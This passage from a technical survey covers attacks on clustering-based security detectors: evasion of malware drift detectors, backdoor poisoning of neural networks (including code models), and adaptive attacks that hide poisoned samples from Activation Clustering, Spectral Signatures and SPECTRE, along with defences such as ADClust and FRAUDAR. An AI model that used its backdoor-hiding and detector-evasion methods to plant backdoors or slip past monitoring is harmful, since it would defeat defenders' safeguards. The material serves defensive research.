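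As the example suggests, when Transcendent used CADE's kind of autoencoder, large changes designed on a surrogate classifier succeeded more often overall than those designed on surrogate autoencoders. The classifier-based changes pushed malware deep into the harmless side, and Transcendent did not penalise them for going too far.

On Windows, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's own internal layer instead of a separate autoencoder. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's training, which is designed to place harmless and malicious files far apart. This complicates the criticism of CADE for being separate from its classifier. The separation may cause CADE to miss some of the classifier's mistakes, but it also means that an attacker who fools the classifier has not automatically fooled the drift detector.

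### Why more poisoned files can help the defender

Adding more poisoned files could also lower the overall success rate, against both CADE and Transcendent with an autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the reconstruction loss. The autoencoder has to rebuild each poisoned file accurately, which requires keeping the files' embeddings distinct. When too many are embedded near the harmless centroid, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger farther out, and the attacker's malware moves with them.

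Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The table shows the average distance between malware with the trigger and CADE's harmless centroid, for the fewest and the most poisoned files (100 and 1,000 on Windows, 500 and 4,000 on Android).

| CADE's data and embedding size | Change designed on a classifier | On the larger autoencoder | On the smaller autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
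| Windows, 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Android, 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| Android, 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The Windows results are consistent with crowding. Malware moved outward when the embedding was small and the attacker had aimed for the centroid, and slightly inward when the embedding was large. On Android, however, the distance grew by more than a third in the large embedding and by about a tenth or less in the small one. If crowding were the only cause, the distance should have grown more in the small embedding.

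The experiment also skipped a difficult step for the poisoner, which is getting the poisoned files selected for retraining. The defender retrains on the files that the current detector finds most unfamiliar, so a poisoned file must look unfamiliar enough to be selected. After retraining, the same trigger must make malware look familiar. Yang, Lie and Papernot inserted the most unfamiliar poisoned files directly and added no other new software, so the poisoned files had no competition for selection. The largest test used 4,000 Android apps, which is eight times as many as the analyst would inspect in a month and nearly all the harmless apps the attacker knew.

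### Limiting the drift signal

An attacker who knows about drift detection can try to limit the signal while designing the change. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, added a penalty for drift to an ordinary evasion attack on a classifier trained on Bodmas. Their attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}(x')+\alpha R(x',x),$$

where the first term falls as the classifier becomes surer that the altered file $x'$ is harmless. The second penalises differences from the original malware $x$, with a strength set by $\alpha$. One version of $R$ is the straight-line distance between the two files. Another, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole batches of altered and original malware.

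Acharya and Zhang measured drift by comparing the classifier's outputs for altered malware with its outputs for the original malware. The table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the average population stability index, which rises as the two sets of outputs diverge. The limits are in standard deviations of each feature. Acharya and Zhang did not test CADE or any other detector that judges files one by one.

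| Largest change per feature | No penalty | Distance penalty | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% (0.10) | 2.6% (0.05) | 3.1% (0.10) |
| 0.05 | 22.4% (0.33) | 2.9% (0.07) | 17.4% (0.22) |
| 0.1 | 72.0% (0.51) | 3.1% (0.08) | 58.5% (0.30) |
| 0.2 | – | 3.5% (0.09) | 94.9% (0.33) |

The distance penalty kept drift low but cut the attack's success rate to between 2.6% and 3.5%. Some or all of those successes may be malware that the classifier would have missed anyway. Without the penalty, the success rate was 3.1% at a limit one-tenth of the lowest in the table, which suggests that the classifier normally misses about 3% of malware.

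Acharya and Zhang conclude that the MMD penalty makes an attack more detectable, but their tests showed this only for very small changes, where hardly any malware got through. With larger changes, the penalty gave the attacker a better trade-off between evasion and drift. At a limit of 0.2, about 95% of the malware in the penalised attack passed, with less drift than the unpenalised attack caused at 0.1, when 72% passed.

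Their measure of drift may also make hiding look harder than it is. A successful attack has to change the classifier's output from malicious to harmless, so a comparison restricted to malware will always detect it. A real monitor can't be restricted this way, because the malware isn't labeled in advance. An attacker's few files among thousands of others might barely change the overall distribution.

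The freedom to change features, by contrast, makes the attack look easier. The attacker could see inside the classifier and could raise or lower any of the 2,381 features, whereas Yang, Lie and Papernot allowed increases in only 17 of them. Acharya and Zhang changed feature values rather than the programs themselves, which leaves the inverse feature-mapping problem unsolved. Their 95% therefore does not estimate how often working malware would succeed.

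### Imitating one category of harmless software

Harmless software varies, and an attacker may find it easier to imitate one kind. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, collected 3,799 Windows programs, made up of malware and five categories of harmless software (office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools). The features were each program's imports, which are the operating-system functions it declares it may use. The attacker could add imports but not remove any.

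For each malicious program, the attacker used a model trained only on harmless software to find the category that the program most resembled. A second model ranked the missing imports by how much they would help the program pass as a member of that category, and the attacker added the highest-ranked ones. The attacker knew the features and had representative training data, but had no access to the detector's internals. The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

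| Imports added | Chosen by the model | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding twenty imports is a modest change, since the average malicious program already had 111. Allowing the attacker only to add imports did little to stop the attack, but the choice of imports mattered a great deal.

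With 20 added imports, 99% of the malware that evaded the detector was placed in the intended category. The target was always the category that the malware already resembled, so this does not show that an attacker can choose any category. Even with random imports, about 84% of the malware that evaded the detector was placed there.

Dautartas and colleagues also rebuilt ten real malware files with 50 extra imports each, using a method designed to keep the programs working. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, though at least 12 still flagged each file. They did not report a comparison with files rebuilt with random imports, so part of the fall may come from the rebuilding itself.

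Dautartas and colleagues did not test a drift detector either. Each added import is normal for the category, which should help the malware look familiar, but the malicious imports remain, and the combination may be unlike any program in the training data. With 50 added imports, most of the malware moved into the target clusters in the detector's own embedding, but an independent autoencoder might place it elsewhere, as CADE's did when the changes were large. Dautartas and colleagues recommend monitoring what programs do when they run. The disguise should matter less there because the original code has no reason to call the added functions.

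## Poisoned training samples hidden among clean ones

An attacker's poisoned samples must change what the classifier learns while passing for ordinary members of their class, because the defender may cluster the training data and delete any group that looks out of place. These requirements conflict, since a sample that strongly affects the classifier tends to look unusual in the classifier's internal representations.

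### Backdoors and latent separability

A backdoor makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger. In the earlier example of dogs labelled "cat", the trigger is a small yellow square and "cat" is the target class. The classifier still works normally on other inputs, so testing its accuracy on clean data doesn't expose the backdoor. The attacker can pick a trigger that is easy to use later, such as a sticker on a road sign. Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code always succeeded, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

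Many filters for such samples assume latent separability, which means that the poisoned and clean samples of one class form separate clusters in a neural network's internal representation, while a class without poisoned samples forms only one. This representation is a list of numbers, much like an embedding, that the network computes from the input before it chooses a class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain that the clusters should separate because the network gives both groups the same answer for different reasons. It classifies a real cat as a cat because of its cat features, but a planted dog as a cat because of its dog features together with the yellow square.

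When a defender uses clustering to find poisoned training samples, the features come from a network trained on those samples, so the attacker can influence the space in which the defender looks for clusters. In malware detection, by contrast, the defender chooses the features.

### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues) is the filter in the dogs-and-cats example. The defender trains the network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for each sample, reduces them to about ten dimensions, and uses k-means to split each class into two clusters.

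K-means splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poisoned samples, so the defender needs a further test to tell which classes are poisoned. The simplest test compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes of handwritten digits split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poisoned samples split 85 to 15. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the removed samples. When the researchers removed 9s that had been given a trigger and labelled as 0s, the retrained network classified 90% of them as 9s and 1% as 0s.

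With a tenth of each digit class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network learns, not the images themselves. The method also separated the groups perfectly on road signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text, which appeared among the main words of the smaller cluster, where a human reviewer could see it.

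Some of the tests were less reliable. The silhouette score for one class of road signs was 0.09 both with and without poisoned samples. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a more serious overlap for triggers that work on unpoisoned networks, with many sets of clean images scoring higher than sets that contained triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate the groups well.

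Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade their defence, because an attacker would have to make poisoned samples whose activations resemble those of the target class without knowing how the defender would design or train the network. But their experiments included no attacker who tried to evade detection.

### Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same separation without forming clusters. For each class, the defender subtracts the average representation $\hat R$ from every sample's representation $R(x_i)$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each sample then gets the outlier score

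$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned samples they expect, and then retrains the network.

The direction of greatest variation points to the poisoned samples only if they are numerous enough and far enough from the clean ones. If they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class and their average lies at distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. Suppose clean cat photographs have a variance of 4 along one direction, which reflects the brightness of the background, and 1 along every other. The average of the poisoned samples lies 10 away from the clean average along one of the other directions. If the poisoned samples make up 10% of the class, the variance in that direction is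 $1+9=10$, and the defender can identify them by their scores. If they make up 1%, the variance is only about 2. Brightness is then the direction of greatest variation, so the defender deletes clean photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as cats in snow.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the distance is at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the class that is poisoned and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. That is about $8\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and $24\sigma$ when 1% is. The method may also work at shorter distances, but the guarantee weakens as the attacker plants fewer samples.

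The experiments used small colour photographs, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%, compared with the 1.2% of the same images that a clean network would misclassify. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to make the clean images more varied.

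SPECTRE, a later method by Hayase and colleagues, deals with the case where natural variation hides the poisoned samples. It estimates how clean samples vary and rescales the representation so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, this reduces the variance of brightness to 1, while the poisoned direction has a higher variance of about 2. An ordinary estimate would include the poisoned samples and rescale the variance in their direction to 1 as well, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which a small number of outliers cannot distort much.

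*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on training sets compressed into a few artificial images. SPECTRE separated the groups well on some data, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on one collection of photographs, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

### Weakening the link between trigger and label

The first signs that poisoned samples might not separate from clean ones in latent space came soon after these defences. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures with the poisoned class already identified. That class contained 100 poisoned images, and the defence was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100, apparently because they were barely separated from the clean images.

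*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) attacks the assumption that networks represent planted and clean samples separately. It suggests two reasons why they normally do. First, a planted dog has every feature of a dog, so the network must learn a very strong trigger signal to outweigh them. Second, a network that has learned the shortcut "yellow square means cat" can ignore the rest of the image, so nothing in training pushes it to represent planted dogs and real cats alike.

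Both reasons depend on the trigger being a reliable sign of the target class. The attacker can make it less reliable by also planting images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use both the trigger and the rest of the image, and its representation of the poisoned samples mixes the two. Qi and colleagues also varied the triggers, so that the poisoned samples had less in common, and used weaker triggers in training than in the later attack.

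They compared two versions of this attack with six existing ones on the same kind of small photographs. Each attack placed 150 mislabelled samples in a class of about 5,000. The table gives the share of these samples that each defence removed and, in brackets, the attack's success rate after the defender retrained the network. SCAn, another defence, checks each class for signs of two groups.

| Defence | Six existing attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
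|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (89–100%) | – (77%) | – (98%) |
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% (1–96%) | 13% (62%) | 10% (93%) |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% (1–95%) | 0% (76%) | 0% (98%) |
| SCAn | 0–100% (1–88%) | 0% (78%) | 0% (98%) |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% (1–8%) | 7% (69%) | 0% (95%) |

SPECTRE was the only defence that reliably stopped the existing attacks, and the adaptive attacks defeated it too. Activation Clustering failed even against some attacks that weren't designed to evade detection. One reason may be that the 150 poisoned samples were only 3% of the class, so k-means found a better split among the clean images. When one of the existing attacks used 300 poisoned samples, Activation Clustering removed 85% of them, compared with none when it used 150.

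Planting fewer samples did not explain the result by itself, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the samples when there were only 50 and the attacker made no attempt to hide them. Varying the triggers without planting correctly labelled images was not enough either. SPECTRE removed 67%, and the attack's success rate after retraining fell to 9%.

Hiding the poisoned samples makes the backdoor less reliable, and this trade-off limits the attacker much as a perturbation budget would. As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images to the blended-trigger attack, the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, while the attack's success rate without any defence fell from 89% to 74%. Adding still more images reduced the success rate to 57% without hiding the poisoned samples any better. The attack also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled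 samples approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images.

The poisoned samples still differed from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues found this by using the true labels, which mark each sample as poisoned or clean, to find the flat boundary that best divided the two groups. A defender does not have those labels, but a better method might find the difference without them.

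The ranking of the defences also changed with the data. On road signs, SPECTRE removed none of the samples from three of the four existing attacks tested. Spectral Signatures removed 43% and 74% of the adaptive samples, but deleted 18% to 25% of the clean data. A defender who relied on the table above could therefore have chosen a poor method for road signs.

Some defences still work against poisoned samples that are hard to cluster. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network, reduced the success rate of the adaptive patch attack to 2%, but the adaptive blended attack still succeeded 72% of the time. Another method, which retrained the network on clean data, reduced the success rates to 20% and 10% respectively, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images from about 92% to 81%.

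### Learning the representation without labels

The adaptive attack works through the labels, from which the network learns how much to rely on the trigger. A defender can prevent this by learning the representation without labels. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) do this for recordings of spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*.

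The dataset contains 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes. Ten classes are single words, such as "left" and "stop", one is silence and background noise, and one very large class holds 25 other words. The attacker adds a quiet clap to a tenth of the recordings in the large class and relabels them "left". Without a defence, the trained model classifies 99.75% of the large class's test recordings as "left" when they contain the clap.

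The defender trains a network with DINO, a method that learns embeddings without labels. DINO gives two networks different excerpts of the same recording, each with its own added noise and echo, and trains one network to match the other's output. The defender then runs k-means on all the embeddings together and keeps only the recordings whose label is the most common in their cluster. A recording of "tree" with an added clap and the label "left" should land in a cluster with other recordings of "tree", where "left" is a minority label.

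After this first pass, the defender uses the remaining labels to find directions that separate the classes better, and clusters all the recordings again.

| Defence | Poisoned data removed | Clean data removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| Label-free clustering, one pass | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
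| Label-free clustering, two passes | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.25% |

The comparison puts the two older methods at a disadvantage. The attack added about 5,400 false recordings to a "left" class with 3,577 real ones, so most of the class was poisoned. A rule that deletes the smaller cluster would delete the real recordings. Thebaud and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods had been shown to work on data with a smaller share of poisoned samples. They did not test SPECTRE.

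Thebaud and colleagues tried between 12 and 10,000 clusters, and the filter removed less of both the poisoned and the clean data as the number grew. With 12 clusters, each one holds many different words, so the filter deletes correctly labelled recordings that are in the minority. With 10,000, a cluster has fewer than nine recordings on average, and a few similar poisoned ones can form the majority. The results levelled off at around 1,000 clusters, the number the researchers used for their main tests.

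A filter that misses 2% of the poisoned samples in a large attack can still fail. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the defence removed 97.6% of the poisoned recordings, but with the remaining 130 or so, the attack still succeeded 22% of the time. Limiting deletions to the most suspicious class reduced the loss of clean data from 5.5% to 0.26%. But when the attacker poisoned a much smaller class, the defender picked the wrong class to clean and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

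When the clap was five times louder, the defence removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, probably because the embeddings grouped the recordings by the clap instead of the word, making "left" the majority label in those clusters. A person would notice a louder clap more easily, but listening to all 85,000 recordings is impractical.

Thebaud and colleagues did not test the attack of Qi and colleagues. Planting correctly labelled samples should help an attacker less here, because DINO ignores labels and each mislabelled sample would still have a different label from its neighbours. But a filter that looks for wrong labels cannot catch an attack that changes no labels.

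### Backdoors in the clustering model itself

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* exploits a weakness specific to learning without labels. It targets a network that sorts unlabelled photographs into clusters. Training takes two altered views of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and teaches the network to give both views similar embeddings and the same cluster. A trigger that survives the alterations appears in both views and is often easier to match than the object in the photograph, so the network learns to rely on it. The part of training that forms the clusters strengthens this reliance.

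The table shows the share of images in the right cluster when the attacker had added triggers to 10% of the training images.

| Images | Clean model, with trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.5% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 10.4% |

The first column shows that the trigger does little harm to a clean model, so the damage comes from what the poisoned model has learned. "Hidden" means that the backdoor stays inactive on normal images, though the triggers can be visible patches.

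On STL-10, the normalised mutual information was still 0.44 with the trigger, compared with 0.69 without it. The images were therefore still partly grouped by class, but in the wrong clusters. Each class had its own trigger in training, and each test image carried another class's trigger, so the triggers may have moved whole classes into each other's clusters. This would suit an attacker who wanted to send malicious items to a chosen harmless cluster, but the researchers measured only the damage, not whether images reached a particular cluster.

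The main experiment gave the attacker an advantage by assigning a trigger to each class. This requires knowing the classes, which the paper's description of the attacker rules out. When the attacker poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy with the trigger fell to 80.5%, compared with 73.3% in the main experiment.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures can't be applied directly, because they search within labelled classes. The researchers instead tried to repair the poisoned model by training it to imitate a clean one on a hand-checked tenth of the data. On ImageNet-10, this raised accuracy on images containing the trigger from 73.3% to 85.8%. But a defender who already had a clean model for the same task could use that model instead.

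### What the attacker is assumed not to control

Each defence works only if some part of the process is out of the attacker's reach.

| Defence | What the attacker must not control |
|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | How the defender trains the network; more than half of a class, if the defender judges clusters by size or silhouette score |
| Spectral Signatures | The training itself, although the attacker may know the method; more samples than the defender's upper limit |
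| SPECTRE | The same, and enough of the class to distort the estimate of how clean samples vary |
| Label-free clustering | The majority label in each cluster; a trigger strong enough to dominate the embedding |
| Repair with a clean model | The clean model and the hand-checked data |

Qi and colleagues kept their attack within the first three limits and showed that those limits are not sufficient. They note that attackers who control training have gone further and made poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable inside the network.

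Many organisations download a finished network or pay someone else to train it, which gives an attacker that control. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who takes a clean network that the user already trusts and changes only its last layer, under the pretence of improving it. The original training data contains no poisoned samples, so filtering it would find nothing. A user who compared the two networks would see that only one layer had changed, and might conclude that the new network was safe.

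## Detectors designed to make hiding costly

Robust clustering methods, like SPECTRE, limit how far a few unusual points can distort the result. For example, each time trimmed k-means recalculates the centroids, it ignores a fixed share of the points, those farthest from their nearest centroid. The defender can then inspect the ignored points as outliers.

### What trimming removes

Trimming can undo the two-machine bridge in the office example. If the defender trims three of the ten points, trimmed k-means discards the bridge machines at 8 and 11 and the infected computer at 30, because each lies more than 4 from the nearest centroid while every other computer lies within 2.3. Single linkage on the remaining seven computers then separates the desktops from the servers again.

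Without the bridge, trimming one of the eight points also finds the infected computer after it slows to 19, because it is still farther from its centroid than any other computer. But if it slows to 16, it sits between two servers and only 0.5 from their shared centroid, so the algorithm discards the harmless desktop at 5 instead. Trimming a larger share would remove more harmless computers before reaching the infected one. To hide this way, the attacker gives up almost half of the original scanning speed.

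The defender also has to choose in advance what share of the points to trim. If an attacker adds more stray points than the defender trims, some of them will remain in the data.

Few researchers have proposed defences against a sample that already sits inside a normal cluster. Mohus and Li searched the literature up to August 2022, reviewed ten papers on attacks against clustering, and list five that describe no defence. Three of the five concern poisoning and two concern evasion, which is where Mohus and Li place obfuscation. Their count is not entirely consistent, because one of the two evasion papers is the 2013 paper with the digit experiment, which they also credit with suggesting game theory as a defence. They conclude that researchers have not explored how to defend clustering very well.

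### Defensive walls around normal clusters

Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Adversarial Clustering*, assume that attackers will get some points into normal clusters. Their algorithm, ADClust, looks for the part of each cluster that is still safe and leaves the rest for inspection. It needs a large amount of unlabelled data and a handful of labelled examples, both normal and malicious. These examples are too few to train a reliable classifier, but they show roughly where each kind of point lies.

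ADClust first divides the range of each feature into sections that hold about 5% to 10% of the points, which splits the data into cells. To save time, it compares each point only with points in the same or neighbouring cells. It uses the results to set two thresholds,

$$RT=\frac{\text{average distance between points}}{20\,q}, \qquad DT=0.95\;\frac{\text{average number of neighbours}}{\ln N},$$

where $q$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of points. Two points are neighbours if they lie within $RT$ of each other, and a point with more than $DT$ neighbours lies in a crowded area. The constants 20 and 0.95 are settings that worked well in the researchers' tests.

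The labelled examples then train a rough classifier, which gives every other point a score between 0 (malicious) and 1 (normal). ADClust rescales the scores to run from $-k$ to $k$ and multiplies each one by the point's number of neighbours. Suppose $DT$ is 20 and a point has 10 neighbours. With $k=10$, a score of 0.9 becomes 8, which gives a weighted density of 80, so the point can start a normal sub-cluster. A score of 0.55 becomes 1 and gives a density of 10, so the point cannot start one. With $k=30$, the point scored 0.55 would reach a density of 30 and could start one. With a larger $k$, ADClust labels more of the data and leaves smaller mixed regions, but risks more mistakes. Wei and colleagues recommend a value of around 30.

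ADClust then clusters all the points again without the labels and compares the resulting large clusters with the labelled sub-clusters. A large cluster may contain a normal region, a malicious region and a mixed area between them. A cluster with no labelled region may be a new kind of attack, so ADClust leaves it unlabelled.

Finally, ADClust draws a "defensive wall" inside each normal region. If $\hat\mu$ is the region's average and $S$ its covariance, the wall is the ellipse

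$$(x-\hat\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\hat\mu)=\chi^2_q(\alpha),$$

where $\chi^2_q(\alpha)$ is the value that makes the ellipse enclose a share $\alpha$ of a normally distributed population. A second version uses a diamond-shaped wall that encloses the same share. Wei and colleagues compare the result to airport security, where a few passengers use a fast lane and everyone else goes through a slower check. Points inside the wall get the fast lane.

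### The game that sets the wall's size

A small wall sends too many normal points to inspection, and a large one lets attackers in. Wei and colleagues chose the size by modelling a game between the two sides. The attacker moves every malicious point $x$ a fraction $t$ of the way towards the centre $\mu$ of the normal points:

$$x^t=\mu+(1-t)(x-\mu).$$

At $t=0$ nothing moves, and at $t=1$ every point lands on the centre. The attacker earns a fixed amount for each point that gets through, minus a penalty that grows with the distance moved. This penalty replaces the perturbation budget with a price, so the attacker may move a point as far as they like but gains less from it. The defender chooses $\alpha$ to minimise

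$$\text{share of normal points blocked}+c\times\text{share of malicious points admitted},$$

with $c=20$ in the main example.

The outcome depends on who moves first, since the other side sees that move before responding. Wei and colleagues searched for the best strategies in steps of 0.01. The table shows the results for an elliptical wall and one attacker. The normal points were centred on (0, 0), and the attacker's points started around (6, 6).

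| Attacker's penalty for moving | Defender moves first | Attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (mildest) | $\alpha=0.29$, $t=0.78$ | $\alpha=0.95$, $t=0.20$ |
| Linear | $\alpha=0.46$, $t=0.72$ | $\alpha=0.85$, $t=0.39$ |
| Exponential (harshest) | $\alpha=0.83$, $t=0.63$ | $\alpha=0.94$, $t=0.23$ |

A defender who moves first chooses a smaller boundary than one who moves second, and the attacker responds by moving closer to the centre. With the mildest penalty, this smaller boundary leaves 71% of normal points outside. A defender who moves second needs to exclude only 5%. In all six results, the average malicious point still lies outside the boundary.

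A diamond-shaped wall could almost completely discourage one of three attackers. In every such test, the attacker whose points started farthest away moved them by 1% or less.

Wei and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, assuming that the defender moves second. This range is more cautious than their results for that case, which were all between 0.85 and 0.95 with elliptical walls. The caution may be sensible, because the defender does not move second in every system. A defender who clusters each new batch afresh responds to the attacker's latest move, but one who sets up a detector and leaves it running has moved first. The game also assumes that both sides know everything about each other.

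### Results on simulated and intrusion data

Wei and colleagues compared ADClust with two methods that use a few labels to classify the rest of the points. They created three datasets of overlapping groups and labelled 2% of the points. In the first two datasets, ADClust marked the mixed areas and drew walls around nearly pure normal centres, while the other methods assigned every point to one class or the other. The third dataset included a separate group of 100 unlabelled points, which the other methods classified as normal and ADClust left for inspection. The comparisons rely on plots of the regions rather than error rates, and in the first two datasets the attacks had not reached the normal centres.

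The harder test used 25,192 records from the KDD Cup 1999 collection of network connections, each described by seven features. About 40% of the records in the full collection are attacks. With 150 labelled records, attacks made up 73% to 76% of the mixed areas and outliers, depending on $k$. An analyst who started there would find attacks nearly twice as often as one who picked records at random.

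The walls worked less well. Over 100 runs with 100 labelled records each, the median share of normal records inside them was between 85% and 87%, so about one in seven records in the fast lane was an attack. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.6 hardly affected this share, although on normally distributed data it would raise the share of normal points outside the wall from 5% to 40%. The attacks in this collection may have been mixed with normal traffic right up to the centre, so that a smaller wall didn't help. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ADClust blocks many normal records, but do not report how many it blocked here.

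The recorded attacks also predate ADClust, so nobody designed them to evade it. An attacker who knew about the walls would aim for the centre, where points would receive less scrutiny than before.

### The price of a smaller wall

Suppose a defender has 10,000 harmless points drawn from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution. The share outside a circular wall of radius $r$ around the mean is $e^{-r^2/2}$, so about 111 points lie outside at a radius of 3 and about 1,353 at a radius of 2. Shrinking the radius from 3 to 2 therefore sends roughly 1,240 more harmless points to inspection.

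The table compares this cost with how far an attacker has to move a point from (6, 6) to get inside. The last two rows show the walls for $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

| Radius of the wall | Normal points outside | Distance the attacker must move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 5.49 |
| 2 | 1,353 | 6.49 |
| 1.79 | 2,000 | 6.69 |
| 1.35 | 4,000 | 7.13 |

Shrinking the radius from 3 to 2 multiplies the defender's false alarms by 12 but makes the attacker move only 18% farther. The smaller radius is worth the extra false alarms only if moving that much farther breaks the malware.

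Extra features make the same change more expensive. With seven features, as in the intrusion test, about 2,530 of 10,000 normal points lie outside a radius of 3 and about 7,800 outside a radius of 2. The defender would have to inspect some 5,270 more points for the same reduction. (ADClust avoids a fixed radius by choosing the share $\alpha$ instead, but a wall with the same $\alpha$ then reaches farther from the centre.)

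Whether the inspections are worthwhile also depends on how rare attacks are. The game's formula leaves this out because it compares shares, not numbers. With 10,000 normal and 10,000 malicious points, setting $c=20$ makes one missed attack count as much as 20 needless inspections. With 10,000 normal points and only ten malicious ones, the same setting makes it count as much as 20,000. Attacks on real networks are usually rare, so a defender would need to choose $c$ again from the actual costs of an inspection and a missed attack.

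### FRAUDAR and fake followers

A detector that looks for groups can leave individual accounts alone until they act together, which avoids some of these false alarms. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector of this kind, designed to catch sellers of fake followers and reviews. Such a seller controls a set of accounts and has to link them to paying customers. A few hundred accounts that all follow the same few hundred customers form an unusually dense block in the graph of who follows whom.

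The seller can hide the block by adding links from the fake accounts to honest ones, which is called camouflage. They may pick honest accounts at random, or follow celebrities as ordinary users do. They can also hijack real accounts, whose earlier links are genuine. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) explains that camouflage makes a fraudulent group look less synchronised and less isolated, which weakens the signs many detectors rely on. Hooi and colleagues assume that the seller knows the whole graph and how the detector works.

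FRAUDAR gives a set $S$ of accounts and customers the score

$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)},$$

where the sum covers every link from an account $i$ in the set to a customer $j$ in the set, and $d_j$ is the customer's total number of followers. (The full version can also add a suspicion value for each account, based on other evidence.) Dividing by the size of the set, instead of by the number of possible links, means that a large block scores higher than a small one of the same density. Without this, two accounts joined by a single link would count as perfectly dense.

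Suppose 20 fake accounts each follow the same ten customers, who have no other followers. With natural logarithms, each of the 200 links counts for $1/\ln 25=0.31$, so the set of 30 accounts scores $200 \times 0.31/30=2.07$. If every fake account then follows a thousand celebrities, the score stays the same, because the new links lead out of the set and do not change how many followers the customers have. Hooi and colleagues prove that no amount of camouflage can lower a score of this kind.

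The proof would fail if the weight depended on how many accounts each fake account follows, because the seller controls that number. If the same formula were applied to the fake accounts' own links, the group's score would fall from 2.46 to 0.96 after each fake account followed 990 more accounts.

Reducing the weight of links to popular accounts also helps keep celebrities out of the results. If all 20 fake accounts follow a celebrity with a million followers, each link counts for only 0.07, and adding the celebrity to the set would lower the set's score slightly, to 2.05. If every link counted equally, adding the celebrity would raise the score, and the densest set in a social network might consist mostly of famous people and their fans. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) gives a related reason for the weights. A customer whose 100 followers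 are all in the dense block is more suspicious than one with 1,000 followers, 100 of whom are in the block.

### A limit on undetected fraud

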